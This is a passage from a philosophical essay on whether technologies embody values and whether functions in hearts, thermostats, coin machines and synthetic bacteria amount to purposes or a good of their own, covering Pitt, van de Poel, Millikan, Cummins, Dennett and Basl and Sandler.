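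Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates action. He then considers the best-known example of a supposedly political artifact, the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. The political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses, and with them the Black passengers who relied on public transport to reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story. Pitt asks where the value would be even if the story were true. A drawing of the bridge gives its height, but this is only a distance, like the depth of the roadbed. The bridge itself consists of bricks and stones, and its supposed values have no colour or weight that anyone can identify.

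He also asks whose values an artifact would contain. A football stadium may represent prestige to a university president and a step towards a professional career to a player.

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller objects that Pitt comes close to assuming his conclusion in his definition of a value, since it is hard to see how a bridge could contain an endorsement. Miller defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether artifacts can have values. He also argues that an artifact can embody a value that most people fail to notice. For example, high bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from sleeping there, but passers-by may take the bars for granted.

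Miller proposes that an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, certain physical features are necessary to perform that function effectively, and there is no other reasonable justification for those features. These conditions are meant to be jointly sufficient, not necessary. If the bars on the bench also help elderly people to stand up, the city has another justification for them. The bench then fails the last condition, and we can no longer conclude from Miller's proposal that it embodies hostility to the homeless.

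Pitt's demand to see the value would also rule out functions. A bridge's function has no weight or colour, but the bridge is still for carrying traffic. Miller claims only that an artifact can embody values within a human context, which Pitt disputes. Miller says that a gun floating in outer space is neutral, because values depend on a context of use and on a system for evaluating what happens there.

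### Dikes, dunes and bread knives

In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) argue that some artifacts, such as a sea dike, embody values. They require that an embodied value depend on the artifact's own physical properties. A rare stamp does not embody the value it gets from its rarity, because rarity is not a physical property. They also take embodied values to be final, meaning they are more than means to other values, and extrinsic, meaning they depend on something outside the artifact.

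On their account, an artifact embodies a value V if it meets two conditions:

1. Its designers designed it for V.
2. Its use is conducive to V.

The conditions must also be connected. Designing the artifact for V must be what gives its designed properties the potential to achieve or contribute to V in appropriate circumstances.

A sea dike meets both conditions. Engineers design it to keep people safe from floods, and it does so because they chose its height and slope for that purpose. It therefore embodies safety, even in a decade without storms, since the account requires only the potential to protect. A badly designed pacemaker meets the first condition but not the second. Its designers meant it to improve the patient's well-being, but it does not.

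A bread knife is conducive to killing in the sense that it can be used to kill, but it does not embody the disvalue of killing, because its designers made it to cut bread. Kroes and van de Poel also deny that a knife embodies the good things people do with it. A knife's function is to cut, which is clearly separate from any final value that cutting may serve, whereas a sea dike's function is to protect against flooding, which is hardly distinguishable from safety.

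The account also gives a plausible result for the thumbscrew. Its makers designed it to cause suffering, and it does when used, so it embodies a disvalue even in a display case. This explains why a thumbscrew seems worse than a bread knife that someone has used as a weapon, a difference the neutrality thesis has trouble accounting for.

The contrast between dike and knife is weaker, because it depends on how one describes their functions. One could say that the dike's function is to hold back the sea and that safety is a further benefit, just as a meal is a further benefit of the knife. A cutler who rounds the tip of a knife to prevent injuries has designed the knife for safety, so that knife also meets the two conditions for embodying safety.

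Natural dunes may protect a village as well as any dike, but nobody designed them, so they do not embody safety. The villagers have the same reason to look after the dunes as they would a dike, so that reason does not depend on embodied value. It would disappear if nobody lived or worked behind the dunes or had any other interest in the land.

Van de Poel has since tied embodied value more explicitly to reasons. If something embodies a value, people have a reason to favour it or to use it in a certain way, and that reason must come from the thing itself. Someone who has promised to give away a vase has a reason to protect it from theft, but that reason comes from the promise. The dike is an intermediate case. The reason to maintain it depends on its physical properties, since a lower dike would not keep the water out, but those properties matter only because of the people they protect. A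 river dike can also keep one village dry by sending more water towards another, so whether it is good depends partly on whose safety counts.

In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, Klenk (2020) objects to letting designers' intentions partly determine which values an artifact embodies. He argues that this makes the values hard to know and leaves no room for them to change. He suggests looking at which actions an artifact makes more likely in given circumstances. Van de Poel worries that without intentions, artifacts would embody the values of every possible misuse, so the bread knife would embody killing. Klenk's proposal may avoid this, because a bread knife makes slicing bread much more likely and killing hardly more likely.

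Van de Poel allows for change differently, by treating an artifact as a physical structure together with a plan for using it. Users who invent a new use and communicate it to others have in effect redesigned the artifact, which can then embody new values without any change in its material. A decision can therefore change the values an artifact embodies, but only if the new use also promotes them.

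### Systems that adapt

Van de Poel extended the account to AI systems in 2020. He treats them as sociotechnical systems, which combine artifacts, people, and the rules people follow (institutions). AI systems also contain artificial agents (programs or robots that can act autonomously and adapt) and technical norms (coded rules that regulate those agents).

The two conditions apply to each component except the people. A rule that drivers keep to the right embodies safety if the people who made it designed it for safety and following it makes the roads safer. Van de Poel thinks it would be a category mistake to say that people embody values, because nobody designs them. People have values and can embed them in other things. He holds that artificial agents can embody values but cannot embed them in anything else, because they have no intentions. He acknowledges that any list of differences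 between people and artificial agents will be somewhat controversial. This difference matters a great deal to his account because it implies that if one artificial agent designed another without human direction, the second would embody no values, however reliably it kept people safe.

People rarely design a whole sociotechnical system from the start, so van de Poel relaxes the first condition for systems. A system embodies a value if it is conducive to that value because of components that people designed for that value. The other components need not embody the value, and the people in the system need not hold it. Designers can therefore embed a value by changing a rule or a technical norm, without rebuilding the rest of the system.

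This account has difficulty with unintended effects. Suppose a recommender system, designed to serve its customers, regularly traps them in echo chambers. Since nobody designed it to do this, on this account it does not embody a disvalue. Van de Poel replies that once designers know about a systematic harm, they have an obligation to design against it. Until they do, the system fails to embody a positive value that it should have. This rightly holds the designers responsible, but it describes a system that reliably misleads people only as lacking a value.

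Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) warn in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* that machine learning may lead AI systems to "disembody" the values that designers put into them. An artificial agent disembodies a value when it changes so much that it is no longer conducive to that value, even in normal conditions. Giving the agent an explicit representation of the value may help prevent this, but it is not enough for embodiment. Van de Poel says that agents that learn values from their surroundings embody none at first and may pick up bad values as well as good ones. He therefore recommends continuous human oversight and redesign. In a later chapter, *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, he again stresses that learning systems are harder to control than traditional ones.

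Suppose a hospital commissions a system to prioritise the most urgent patients. It works well at first, but as it learns from staff feedback, it gradually comes to favour patients whose cases are quick to close. On van de Poel's account, the system embodied patient safety and has now disembodied it. The hospital should correct the system because patients with urgent conditions are waiting too long, and they would have the same complaint if nobody had designed it for safety.

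## Whether the function of a heart or a coin machine is a purpose

The hospital's system, like the dike and the knife, is for whatever people want from it. A heart also seems to be for something, though nobody designed it. It pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but biologists treat only the pumping as its function. If that function both explains why hearts are there and sets a standard that a heart can fail to meet, it is a purpose that nobody imposed. Philosophers disagree about whether it does both, and their theories give different answers about the noise and about hearts that cannot pump.

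### Why the heart is there

In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition meant to cover hearts and artifacts alike. The function of X is Z if two things are true:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump, and the pumping results from the heart being there. The thumping also results from the heart being there, but it isn't why animals have hearts, so it is a side effect. A vending machine has a coin slot because the slot lets coins in. A designer chose the slot for that reason, but Wright's definition doesn't require a designer, since natural selection can also preserve a thing because of what it does. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright with changing the direction of the debate and regards much of the later work as refinement of his idea.

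Christopher Boorse, another American philosopher, argued in *Wright on functions* (1976) that the definition counts too many things as functions. Suppose a hose in a laboratory leaks a gas that knocks out any scientist who tries to seal the leak. The leak is still there because it gives off gas, and the gas comes out because the leak is there. Both conditions are met, but nobody would say the leak's function is to knock out scientists, or call a slower leak defective.

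The usual reply is that the gas explains only why the leak has lasted. The leak began because the rubber deteriorated, and no earlier leak produced this one by emitting gas. Hearts are different because earlier hearts, by pumping, helped their owners to live and have offspring with hearts. This reply deals with the leak, but it changes the definition, because it now explains a heart by what other hearts did in the past.

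### What earlier hearts did

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander built this appeal to the past into their definitions of function. On the selected-effect account, a thing's function is the past effect for which it was selected. In Neander's version, an organ's function is what earlier organs of that type did that contributed to the fitness of the animal's ancestors and caused selection to favour the genes behind the organ. Ancestral hearts both pumped and thumped, and selection preserved hearts that do both, but only pumping counts as a function because only pumping helped the ancestors survive.

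Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, offers a broader account, which also covers words, customs and tools. Put roughly, a thing has the function F if it meets either of these conditions:

- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists because they did.
- Something whose own function was to achieve F produced it as a means to F.

A heart meets the condition about copying. A can opener built on a completely new principle isn't copied from earlier ones, but it can get its function from its inventor's intention, which has the function of getting cans open. Boorse's leak meets neither condition.

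One objection to explaining functions by natural selection is that the physician William Harvey could not have had it in mind when he announced in 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin, that the heart circulates the blood. Millikan replies that she is not describing what people have in mind when they speak of functions. Water is H₂O, though people talked about water long before they knew any chemistry. Neander defended the account as an analysis of a concept, but she meant the concept used by present-day biologists, not Harvey's.

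Millikan also accepts that if scattered molecules happened to form your exact double, the double's heart would pump, but pumping would not be its function, because the heart would have no history. She compares the double to fool's gold, which has the marks of gold without being gold. Nothing so intricate has ever arisen without the right history, she says, so intricate structure is a reliable sign of function, but history is what gives a thing its function.

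This is a fair defence of a theory about actual hearts, but it is less helpful to anyone who hopes that functions will show what is good for a creature. The double would die if its heart stopped, just as you would, so its ancestry cannot be what makes pumping important to it.

### What the heart contributes now

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejects the assumption that a thing's function explains why it is there. Artificial pumps can also circulate blood, so we can't deduce from circulation that a heart is present. He argues that even when such a deduction works, it doesn't explain why the thing is there. We can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that tall.

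Cummins uses the functions of parts to explain what a larger system can do. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker or machine can do a simpler task, which is its function on the line. On his definition, the function of a part in a system is to do Z, relative to an analysis of something the system can do, if the part can do Z and the analysis appeals to that ability. The circulatory system can carry food, oxygen and waste around the body partly because the heart can pump, so relative to an analysis of that ability, the heart's function is to pump.

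The heart's noise is a harder case for Cummins's account. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and together these sounds make up the noise of a mammal's circulation. Someone could explain the throbbing in that noise by citing the heart's thump, which would seem to make thumping a function. Cummins replies that analysis is worthwhile when simple abilities, organised in a complex way, add up to a sophisticated ability of a different type. Explaining a noise by smaller noises achieves very little. He admits that this is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between functions and other effects.

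He also mentions that heart sounds help doctors diagnose disease. The thump may well have a function relative to an analysis of how a clinic detects faulty valves. This is not absurd, but it means that a heart has as many functions as there are interesting abilities it can help explain.

Cummins's account has an advantage in biology. He imagines that flying stops helping pigeons to survive, perhaps because food is plentiful and predators are few. We would still say that their wings enable them to fly, and an anatomist could still explain how. But Millikan points out that clouds also have a function in this sense, since they make rain in the water cycle, though they have no purpose. Cummins could agree, because he wanted to describe a kind of scientific explanation, not to find purposes in nature.

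### Parts that keep each other going

*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) seeks to explain why a part is there without relying on distant ancestors. On this account, a part has a function if it contributes to a system that maintains itself, and if that system produces and maintains the part. The heart sends oxygen to the body's cells, and the body keeps the heart muscle in repair. The heart's sound is not a function because it does not help maintain the body. The system must also have distinct parts that make distinct contributions. This excludes a candle flame, which maintains itself by vaporising the wax it burns but has no such parts.

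Moosavi points out in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* that the organisational account, like Wright's, explains a part by its effects, but it appeals to how the present system works instead of to natural selection. On this account, your accidental double's heart would have a function from its first few beats.

Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that organizational accounts count too many effects as functions and that three attempts to tighten them fail. In an example from Cummins, adrenalin speeds up metabolism, which helps overweight people lose harmful fat. The body makes adrenalin, and losing the fat helps to maintain the body, but burning off fat doesn't seem to be what adrenalin is for. A defender of these accounts must either find a principled way to exclude this benefit or accept it as a function. A selected-effect theorist can exclude it by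 saying that slimming our ancestors was not the reason adrenalin spread.

### Hearts that cannot pump

Nanay (2010) argues in *A Modal Theory of Function* that any theory of function must account for malfunction. When a heart skips a beat, its function is still to pump, and at that moment it malfunctions.

The selected-effect account passes the test easily. A heart so badly formed that it has never pumped is still for pumping, because it descends from hearts that did. Millikan looks to history mainly because what a thing can do now doesn't determine what it is supposed to do. A can opener that won't open a can however hard you force it is still a can opener, and a piece of driftwood may be exactly like an oar without being one.

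Cummins's account fails the test because it requires a part to be capable of performing its function. If a diseased heart cannot pump, pumping is not its function and the heart has not failed at anything. He could answer that most hearts pump and this one is an exception. But Millikan observes that a typical mating display may fail to attract a mate, and attracting one is still what it is for. Cummins does allow people to say that a safety device is for preventing accidents even if it cannot prevent them, but then they are talking about what its designer intended, which his account leaves out.

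Wright's definition says that X *does* Z, so taken literally it also excludes a heart that has never pumped. We can read it as describing what hearts generally do, but then we have to explain why one that has never pumped counts as a heart. The organisational account does better with a weak heart, which pumps less than the body needs to maintain itself, but a heart that has stopped completely no longer contributes anything. A defender can assign the function to hearts as a type, but must then also explain why the stopped heart belongs to that type, and ancestry is the most natural answer.

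### The goal of a thermostat

Another proposal is that purpose depends on how a thing behaves, whatever its history. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow described purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed towards a final condition. They held that it requires negative feedback, in which the gap between a thing's present state and its goal controls what it does next. On their view, a torpedo that steers by the sound of its target has a purpose of its own, but a clock does not, even though people made it for one, because its movement is not directed towards any final condition. The paper became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

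A thermostat is a simple test case for the 1943 account. In an old-fashioned model, a metal strip bends as the room cools, closes a circuit and turns on the heater. When the room is warm enough, the strip straightens and the heater goes off. If the owner sets the dial to 20 degrees, the thermostat corrects any drift from that temperature, so on this account its purpose is to keep the room at 20 degrees.

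A thermostat whose dial has slipped may be set to 20 but hold the room steadily at 26. Its feedback still works, correcting towards 26, so on the cybernetic account its purpose is to keep the room at 26 and nothing is wrong with it. Mossio and colleagues report the same objection in general form, that cybernetic criteria can count faulty behaviour as functional. If the contacts weld together and the heater never goes off, there is no feedback left. On the cybernetic account the thermostat then has no purpose, although its owner would say that it is failing at what it is for.

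They also report that the account has trouble excluding physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom whenever someone nudges it. A cybernetician can answer that nothing in the marble detects its distance from the bottom and uses it to control a separate source of power, as the metal strip does when it controls the heater. That seems a good answer to the marble example, but it doesn't solve the problem of the slipped dial.

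In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) suggest that cybernetics might link the morality of living things and machines, since it found goal-directedness in both. The thermostat gives little support to this, because it maintains 40 degrees as steadily as 20 and nothing in the feedback favours either. Wiener seems to have seen the problem, since he warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. On Millikan's more modest view, which fits the thermostat better, feedback mechanisms are good evidence that a thing has a purpose, but the purpose comes from elsewhere.

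### A coin machine in Panama

If a thing's purpose comes from history or intention, a change of circumstances may leave it unclear which purpose it has. The philosopher Daniel Dennett bases an argument on this in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). He imagines a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state he calls Q, and it releases a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight sometimes puts it into Q too, which is a mistake because Q is for registering quarters.

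Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same effect on it as a US quarter. Accepting a quarter-balboa would have been an error in Ohio, but it is correct once the new owners install the machine to sell drinks for quarter-balboas. Accepting a US quarter is now the error, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks the machine's function depends on what its owners chose it to do, and that while it is in transit there may be no answer to what Q is for.

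Few people would dispute this about a drinks machine, but Dennett makes the bolder claim that it is also true of organisms. He asks us to imagine a man who wants to live to see the twenty-fifth century. The man has himself frozen in a capsule and builds a robot to carry it, find energy and avoid danger for four hundred years. The robot makes its own plans, but its goals derive from the man's. Dennett, borrowing an idea from the biologist Richard Dawkins, argues that we are survival machines of the same kind, built by natural selection to preserve genes. Natural selection has no thoughts we could consult, so he concludes that when the evidence supports two accounts of what some part of us is for, there is no deeper fact about which is correct.

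Dennett later added an example about frogs. A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in the wild are usually flies. Suppose zookeepers rescue a dying species and feed it by tossing pellets past the frogs, and that after some generations no living frog has seen a fly. The brain state that triggers the tongue was originally for detecting flies. Dennett thinks there is no exact moment when it becomes a state for detecting pellets.

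Those who defend original purposes, meaning purposes that a thing doesn't borrow from anyone else, can accept that there is no exact moment when a purpose changes. There is no exact moment when day becomes night either, yet noon is certainly day. They can also point out that the owners in Panama can change what Q is for simply by deciding to, whereas the zookeepers can change what the frog's tongue is for only by changing what keeps generations of frogs alive. On Millikan's account, what kept the frog's ancestors alive is a fact of history, whether or not anyone interprets it. Nothing in the drinks machine has a comparable history of its own, although machines that people train rather than build might.

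Dennett's critics can also turn the idea of borrowing against him. The robot can borrow its ends from the man in the capsule because the man has ends. If the man in turn got his from natural selection, which has none, then at some point purposes began without being borrowed from anything that already had them. Dennett would say that they began gradually, and he may be right, but beginning gradually doesn't make a purpose borrowed.

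The defenders do not all agree about hearts. The philosopher John Searle held that people's thoughts have original meaning, while a machine's states have only the meaning people give them. But he denied that hearts have functions apart from observers. He thought that nature contains only the fact that hearts pump blood, and that people call this a function because they value survival.

Millikan's answer works for the heart, because hearts were selected for pumping rather than thumping. It works less well for the frog. Flies, food and small dark moving things nearly always went together for its ancestors, so knowing that catching them kept frogs alive doesn't settle which of these the frog's response is for catching. Dennett seems to be right that selection leaves some questions about function open, but this doesn't show that it leaves all of them open.

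### Purposes without foresight

If the selected-effect account gives the best case for treating function as purpose, an obvious objection is that natural selection plans nothing. It keeps what has worked, and calling the result a purpose may bring back a designer under another name. Aristotle had already made the best reply when he found ends in plants without attributing thoughts to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, selected-effect accounts ground functions fully in natural selection rather than in psychological notions such as intention. The heart's pumping explains why hearts exist through its effects on past generations, and this explanation requires no foresight.

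The reply does more to show that a function explains why a part exists than that it sets a standard the part can fail to meet. A wall that falls down fails by its builder's plan, but a heart that stops departs from what ancestral hearts did, and someone might ask why that should count as a failure. Millikan answers that "heart" groups things by what they are for, which resembles MacIntyre's point about watches. On this view a heart can be good or bad as a heart, but it does not follow that a part's success benefits the animal. Cummins mentions that in some species, including certain salmon, the working of the sex organs kills the animal. Those organs do exactly what selection favoured them for, which is a reason to be cautious about deriving an organism's interests from its functions.

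A part can also have several functions, as feathers both keep a bird warm and help it fly. Talk of *the* purpose of a thing suggests only one, but a thing can have several purposes, and selection can favour a part for more than one effect. A single effect can also be described in several ways, since the heart delivers oxygen by pumping blood and keeps the animal alive by delivering oxygen. Neander suggested starting with what the part itself does, which for the heart is pumping blood. A climber's heart may pump strongly in thin air and still deliver too little oxygen, though nothing is wrong with the heart.

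When a thing has several functions, it is harder to infer from them what the thing should be like. Thicker plumage would keep a bird warmer but might make it a worse flier. Warmth and flight each set a standard for feathers, but neither standard determines how much warmth the bird should give up to fly better.

Use can change function as well. Cummins imagines that a large stone fragment fell from an ancient building onto a mosaic of the zodiac and stuck there, and that local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. He is willing to say that telling the time is the stone's function. But the stone is there because it fell, so its function cannot explain its presence and is not a purpose.

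Millikan would describe the stone differently. She could say that it functions *as* a sundial, just as a rock may function as a paperweight, but that telling the time is not what it is for. If the villagers start to prop the stone up every winter because they need to know the time, its use begins to explain why it is still there, and it becomes reasonable to call that use a purpose. The purpose of an organ can change too. Penguins' wings are for swimming but descend from wings that were for flying. That change took many generations of selection, whereas the stone can gain a purpose once villagers start maintaining it to tell the time.

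### Amulets

The philosopher Beth Preston uses the term "phantom functions" for the functions of artifacts that cannot do what they are for. People have made and copied amulets against the evil eye for thousands of years, for example, but no amulet has ever turned the evil eye away. If a thing's function must be something its predecessors actually did, protection cannot be the function of an amulet, though everyone who buys one would say it is.

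One reply is that amulets do achieve something. Perhaps they make their wearers feel safer, and craftsmen keep copying them because of this. Their function would then be reassurance. This may explain why amulets are common, but it gives them a purpose that their wearers would reject, and a wearer who came to believe it might well take the amulet off.

Millikan's account offers a better reply, because it lets a thing get its function from whatever produced it. Intentions in general have the function of bringing about what people intend, even if this one cannot succeed. So the amulet is for protection because its maker meant it to protect. On Baker's view, the amulet does not malfunction, and neither does the clock meant to run for ever without power.

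The reply saves the amulet's purpose by making it depend on someone's mind. Cummins notes that a part is present in an artifact at most because the designer *believed* it would work, not because it actually works. An artifact's purpose can therefore rest entirely on a mistake. Hearts are different on the selected-effect account, because pumping could not have become their function if no heart had ever pumped.

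### The watch and the tree

Immanuel Kant distinguished organisms from artifacts differently. In sections 64 and 65 of his *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he says that a thing is a natural purpose if it is both cause and effect of itself. His example is a tree, which meets this description in three ways. It produces other trees of its species. It produces itself as an individual, by turning what it takes in into its own material as it grows. And its parts preserve one another, since the tree produces the leaves and the leaves keep the tree alive, so that stripping them off repeatedly would kill it.

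In a watch, each part is also there for the sake of the others. One wheel moves the next but does not produce it. A watch does not make other watches, replace a missing part or repair itself when it goes wrong. Its cause lies outside it, in someone who had an idea of the whole. Kant says a machine has only the power to move, while an organism also has a formative power, which it passes on to materials that lacked it.

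This counts against treating functions as purposes in general, because a spring in a watch has a function as clearly as a leaf does. The best reply is that the spring does have a purpose, but an imposed one. Kant thought that a watch exists for its maker's purpose. His contrast is therefore between two sources of purpose, and it does not show that functions are not purposes.

Kant thought that we have to judge organisms as if they had purposes in order to study them at all, but he took this to be a fact about our way of understanding, not a discovery that organisms really have purposes. He also thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain a blade of grass without appeal to design. Selected-effect theorists believe that Darwin did much of what Kant thought impossible. If they are right, hearts really are there because of what they do. The organisational account keeps a criterion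 closer to Kant's own, that an organism's parts produce one another, but treats this as a plain fact about the organism.

The drinks machine in Panama fails Kant's test. Its slot takes in coins, the coins pay the company that owns the machine, and the company replaces the slot when it wears out. Unlike a watch on a shelf, the slot helps bring about its own replacement, but only through people who want the money. If the company goes bankrupt, the machine may go on accepting quarter-balboas until a part breaks and nobody replaces it. A cell that engineers had designed, but which grew, divided and rebuilt its own parts, would pass the test even though it had a maker.

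## Whether a synthetic bacterium has a good of its own

Engineers have already come close to making such a cell. In 2010 Daniel Gibson and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute built the entire genome of a bacterium by chemical synthesis, copying the DNA sequence of *Mycoplasma mycoides*. They put this genome into a living cell of a related species in place of that cell's own, and the cell grew and divided under the control of the synthetic genome.

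The philosopher Christopher Preston had argued two years earlier that synthetic biology breaks with evolution, because its engineers no longer start with a working genome and modify it. Holm (2012), in *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*, thinks this exaggerates the break. The 2010 cell's genome was a copy of a natural one except for a few "watermarks", stretches of DNA that identify it as synthetic, and the rest of the cell came from a natural bacterium.

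A synthetic bacterium is a problem for anyone who divides things into those with natural ends and those with imposed ones. Engineers made it for their own purposes, but it feeds, grows and repairs itself as a natural bacterium does. If being made for a purpose prevents a thing from having ends of its own, then detergent that bursts the synthetic bacterium's membrane does it no harm, although the same detergent harms the natural one. If a thing made for a purpose can still have ends of its own, we need some other reason to deny that things can go well or badly for a car.

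### From selection to a good of its own

The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler accept that things can go well or badly for the cell, and they conclude that the same is true of the car. They begin with living things that feel nothing, such as a sugar maple. A maple can *have* an interest in sunlight without *taking* an interest in it, since only taking an interest requires awareness. But anyone who says acid rain is bad for the maple has to explain what makes this true, without appealing to what the tree wants or to what people want from it. Basl and Sandler explain it with an argument from three premises.

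1. An organism's parts and processes have a selection history, meaning that they exist because earlier ones had certain effects.
2. If a thing's parts and processes have a selection history, the thing is goal-directed.
3. If a thing is goal-directed, it has a good of its own, and its goals determine what that good is.
4. So the organism has a good of its own.

The second premise relies on the selected-effect account of function. Basl and Sandler claim that no other account explains how a part can have a purpose, though they don't claim that it is the only correct account of function. The third premise, which they call the sufficiency thesis, takes the argument from fact to value. It is appealing because once a thing has goals, it seems natural to call whatever promotes them good for it.

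The synthetic bacterium satisfies the first premise in two ways, because natural selection shaped the genes and the engineers then chose to copy them. But the premises also allow selection by designers, who gave wheelbarrows two handles, cars wheels and thermostats a metal strip because of what these parts do. If the argument shows that maples have a good of their own, it shows the same for wheelbarrows, cars and thermostats. Holm (2017), in *Teleology and biocentrism*, calls this a problem of scope.

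Basl and Sandler see three ways to respond:

- deny that a selection history makes a thing goal-directed
- deny that being goal-directed is enough, and find something further that organisms have and artifacts lack
- accept that artifacts have a good of their own

Basl and Sandler reject the first because they think that without selection histories nobody could explain why acid rain is bad for a maple. They also answer Boorse's counterexamples. Besides the leaking hose, Boorse described a man who breaks a barking dog's leg to hurt it. The fracture is there because it causes pain, yet causing pain is surely not its function. Basl and Sandler reply that an intention and an action may make a thing function *as* something without giving it a function, as with the stone that served as a sundial. They admit that they have no worked-out theory of what else a designer must do to give a thing a function.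 This is a serious gap, because their conclusion about cars depends on designers being able to give things functions.

### Looking for a difference

Most people would prefer the second response, and Basl and Sandler consider several differences that might justify it. The most obvious is that a maple is alive and a car is not, but they think that citing this difference without saying why it matters assumes the answer. The ability to respond to damage and self-repair doesn't clearly justify the preference either. A computer speeds up its fan when it gets hot and quarantines infected files, and organisms could have evolved without the ability to heal.

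A natural origin seems no more relevant. Suppose engineers have reduced an organism to the fewest genes it needs to survive and reproduce. If someone takes away its nutrients, it can no longer do either, and this seems bad for it wherever its genes came from. It also doesn't matter whether people made a thing for their own use. Growers bred blueberry bushes for their fruit, but alkaline soil still stunts the bushes and makes them prone to disease.

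An artifact's goals may come from someone else's intentions, but they could still be its own, because the source of a goal doesn't determine whose goal it is. Basl and Sandler imagine parents who use genetics and upbringing to make their child want to be a musician. The goal is still the child's, even though her parents' intentions explain why she has it.

This argument works well for the child and seems to apply to the synthetic bacterium too, but it is less convincing for the thermostat. The child wants to play music now, and she would go on wanting to if everyone forgot what her parents had done. The thermostat has no such desire. Apart from the intentions of its designer and owner, it has only a temperature at which it switches off, and the example of the slipped dial showed that we cannot infer from this which temperature it is supposed to maintain.

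Basl and Sandler find no difference that satisfies them, so they accept that artifacts have a good of their own. To make this sound less strange, they point out that people already say it is bad for a car to go without oil. They suggest that even if humans became extinct, it would be bad for our cast-iron pans to sit in water and for our cars to rust. They add that a thing can have a good of its own without anyone having to take that good into account.

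The example of the pans is weaker than it looks. On their account, rust is bad for a pan because it interferes with cooking, but if nobody is left to cook, a clean pan does no better than a rusty one. The example is probably persuasive because people think damage is bad for anything, but their account doesn't imply that. Bombs are also artifacts, and a bomb's goal is to explode, so on their view being destroyed is good for it. They could reply that breeding kills some salmon and is still one of a salmon's goals. But a salmon also has gills and a heart that keep it alive, so its death frustrates some of its goals, whereas exploding on target frustrates none of the goals a bomb was designed for.

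### Corkscrews and weeds

Basl later used the argument against biocentrism, the view that all living things matter morally in their own right. In a review of Basl's 2019 book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, Dunnington sets out the dilemma Basl poses for biocentrists. They usually argue that a weed matters because it has a welfare, or good of its own. Basl thinks only a selection history could give a weed a welfare.

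If selection histories cannot give a thing a welfare, weeds have none, and the usual case for counting them morally fails. If they can, corkscrews and computers have a welfare too, and by the biocentrists' reasoning they matter morally. Basl assumes that nobody will accept this. He concludes that weeds and corkscrews both have a welfare, but that having one is not enough to make a thing matter morally, and that neither has any moral claim on us.

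To support this, Basl imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining machines before she dies. She seems to do nothing wrong if she destroys them. Moosavi points out that we would expect the same verdict if machines had no interests, so the example doesn't show that machines have interests that don't count. In earlier work, Basl suggested that people needn't worry about machines' interests, partly because human psychological interests always take precedence. Moosavi replies that if machines do have interests, it is unclear why even our weakest whims should outweigh them.

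Biocentrists also have some replies to Basl's dilemma. Dunnington suggests they could base moral status on something other than welfare. A biocentrist who believes in God could say that only things God has selected for a purpose have a welfare. This would include weeds and exclude corkscrews, but it is hard to say whether it would include a bacterium whose genome people assembled. The most important reply here is that something other than a selection history can explain why things go well or badly for a weed.

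### A cell built from scratch

Before Basl and Sandler wrote, the biocentrist Gary Varner had tried to exclude artifacts from having biological interests. In his 1998 account, an organism has a biological interest in whatever helps its parts perform their biological functions, and only natural selection can give parts these functions. A tree has an interest in sunlight because its leaves need light for photosynthesis, and trees have leaves because photosynthesis helped earlier trees survive. Can openers have no biological interests because they are not products of natural selection.

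Varner's theory can probably account for the bacterium of 2010, since natural selection shaped almost everything in it. Holm therefore imagines a harder case, a cell called Arto that researchers assemble from non-living chemicals. Arto has a membrane that controls what enters and leaves, and it uses some of what enters to maintain the membrane. If the membrane stops filtering, Arto can't survive. The same damage would harm a yeast cell, but on Varner's theory it doesn't harm Arto, because Arto has no ancestors, so its membrane has no biological function.

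Varner concedes that some possible organisms would have no biological interests and that this makes his case for biocentrism partial. Holm notes that if Arto's descendants come to vary in ways that affect their survival, natural selection could give them interests. Varner's view therefore has the odd consequence that a descendant could have an interest in its membrane even if it were exactly like Arto, which had none.

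Moosavi adds that Varner never explains why natural selection should create interests when a designer's selection does not. Varner's restriction to natural selection may also fail to exclude some things that have no interests. The philosopher Mark Bedau has argued that populations of the crystals that form clay can meet the conditions for natural selection, yet nobody thinks clay can benefit from anything.

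In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl replies to Holm by dropping the restriction to natural selection. Arto's designers gave it a membrane in order to filter, so the membrane is for filtering. The only remaining cases are organisms that nobody and nothing selected. Basl compares them with a clock that forms by chance when he throws gears over his shoulder. He says the clock isn't for telling the time, so leaving it unwound doesn't frustrate any purpose.

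He seems right about the clock, because a clock's purpose is whatever people want from it. A bacterium that formed by chance would be more like Millikan's accidental double, since it would still die without nutrients. Basl says that a dog that formed by chance would have psychological interests, so torturing it would still be bad for it, but this doesn't help with the bacterium, which has no psychology.

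Extending the account to human selection creates another problem. An oncomouse is a laboratory mouse with a gene that makes it develop cancer. Holm uses the oncomouse to argue against Varner, who might answer that people, not natural selection, chose the gene. Basl cannot give that answer, because his extended account treats human selection like natural selection. If researchers' choices give an organism ends, then getting cancer is one of the mouse's ends, and a tumour is in one respect good for it. Basl could say that the mouse's other ends, such as survival, matter more, but it's hard to believe that the tumour does the mouse any good at all.

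### Flames and hurricanes

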